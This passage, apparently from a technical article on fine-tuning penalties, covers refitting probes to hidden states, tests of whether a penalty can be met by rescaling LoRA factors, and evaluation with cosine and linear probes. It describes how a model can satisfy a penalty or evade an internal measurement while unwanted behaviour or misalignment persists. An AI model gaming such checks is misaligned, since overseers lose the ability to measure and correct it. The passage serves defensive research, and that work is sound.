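Outputs take more work to measure, because the developer has to generate answers or run a second model, and needs a reliable way to score the results. The score may be another proxy, and the model may learn to satisfy it with answers that are useless or merely look good. A penalty on outputs also gives little evidence about behaviour on prompts outside its data. When the penalty is estimated by sampling, a wrong estimate can improve while behaviour gets worse, and the same can happen with the margin between two answers in a preference loss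 such as DPO.

An output penalty can't serve a goal that concerns the inside of the model, such as Bell's, because two models with identical outputs can have hidden states that reveal very different amounts about the prompt. Judging by Bell's distance penalty, adding an output anchor to an internal penalty doesn't fix the internal measurement either.

### A measurement that follows the model

The remaining remedy is to refit the measurement while the model changes. At step t, the developer fits the measurement's parameters φ to labelled hidden states from the current model, and then trains the model on

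λ·R(θ; φ_t), with φ_t = argmin C(φ; θ_t),

where C is the measurement's error on the labelled data. The gradient for the model treats φ_t as fixed. Refitted probes gave much better results than frozen ones in the experiments on harmfulness.

An unrestricted linear probe can compensate for any shift or invertible linear map of the hidden states by changing its weights. A probe with weight decay can't fully compensate. If all hidden states shrink by a factor of 100, the probe needs weights 100 times as large to give the same scores, and weight decay discourages that. The reading can then fall even though the classes are as easy to separate as before. Standardising each coordinate of the hidden states before every refit prevents this.

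Refitting requires labelled examples and extra computation at every step, and it tracks only changes that appear in those examples. The developer still needs other detectors that are not used in training.

### Tests before training

The simplest test is to apply by hand a change that preserves the model's outputs and see whether the penalty changes. For a squared penalty on the LoRA factor A, dividing A by 4 and multiplying B by 4 lowers the penalty to a sixteenth. Using a power of two such as 4 avoids rounding error, except with extremely large or small numbers. The developer should first confirm that the outputs match, then repeat the test with each shift, rotation and stretch on the list.

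The developer can search for changes that nobody listed by training a copy of the model on the penalty and a strong KL anchor over many kinds of prompt, without the new task. If the reading drops while the answers stay the same, the penalty can probably be met by changing the measurement, though the model may instead have lost an internal property that didn't affect those answers. Reversing the change or refitting the measurement can help distinguish the two.

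The penalty must also respond to real harm, because a constant penalty would be invariant to every change but useless. A developer can adapt the method that *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) gives for testing similarity measures. The method compares many representations that differ in function and checks whether a measure ranks their differences in the same order as a separate test of function does. Some of the representations differ mainly in the random seed, which has little effect on function, so a good measure should barely respond to it.

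For a fine-tuning penalty, the comparison could include versions of a model saved as it learns the unwanted behaviour, along with models that learned harmless tasks. The reading should rise with the behaviour, not just with the amount of training. Mildly harmful versions are especially important to include, because a penalty that responds only to severe cases won't discourage mild ones.

### Tests during and after training

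During training, the developer should log norms and angles for hidden states as well as for LoRA factors. Bell's results were easy to interpret because they included both the distances and their ratios. Recording the size of the penalty's gradient relative to the main loss's gradient also helps, because if the penalty has little effect on the model, steady measurements are no evidence that it resists these changes.

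After training, the developer should refit the measurement from scratch, using a method sensitive enough to find what remains. Sun and colleagues recorded hidden states from three chat models playing 30 characters. They tried to identify the character using either the nearest hidden states by cosine similarity or a linear probe, and scored both methods by AUROC.

| Model | Nearest by cosine | Linear probe |
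|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.80 |

The probe has an advantage because it learns which directions matter, whereas the cosine weights all of them. The gap was much smaller when the task was judging the sentiment of single sentences. Still, the results show that a property can have little effect on a cosine measure and yet be easy for a later layer to extract.

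Behaviour should be tested separately, on prompts that were not used to compute the penalty, choose λ or choose which saved model to keep. These prompts should include subjects outside the training data. Someone should also read a sample of the answers, because garbled text can also get a low harm score.

Finally, the developer should train some models for much longer than planned. In the two-weight unit with the void penalty a², the reading eventually falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is training time, so doubling the training time lowers it by only 29 per cent. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with a slope of −½. The graph should also show a separate measure of behaviour, because the penalty on blocked features stayed near zero while misalignment returned.
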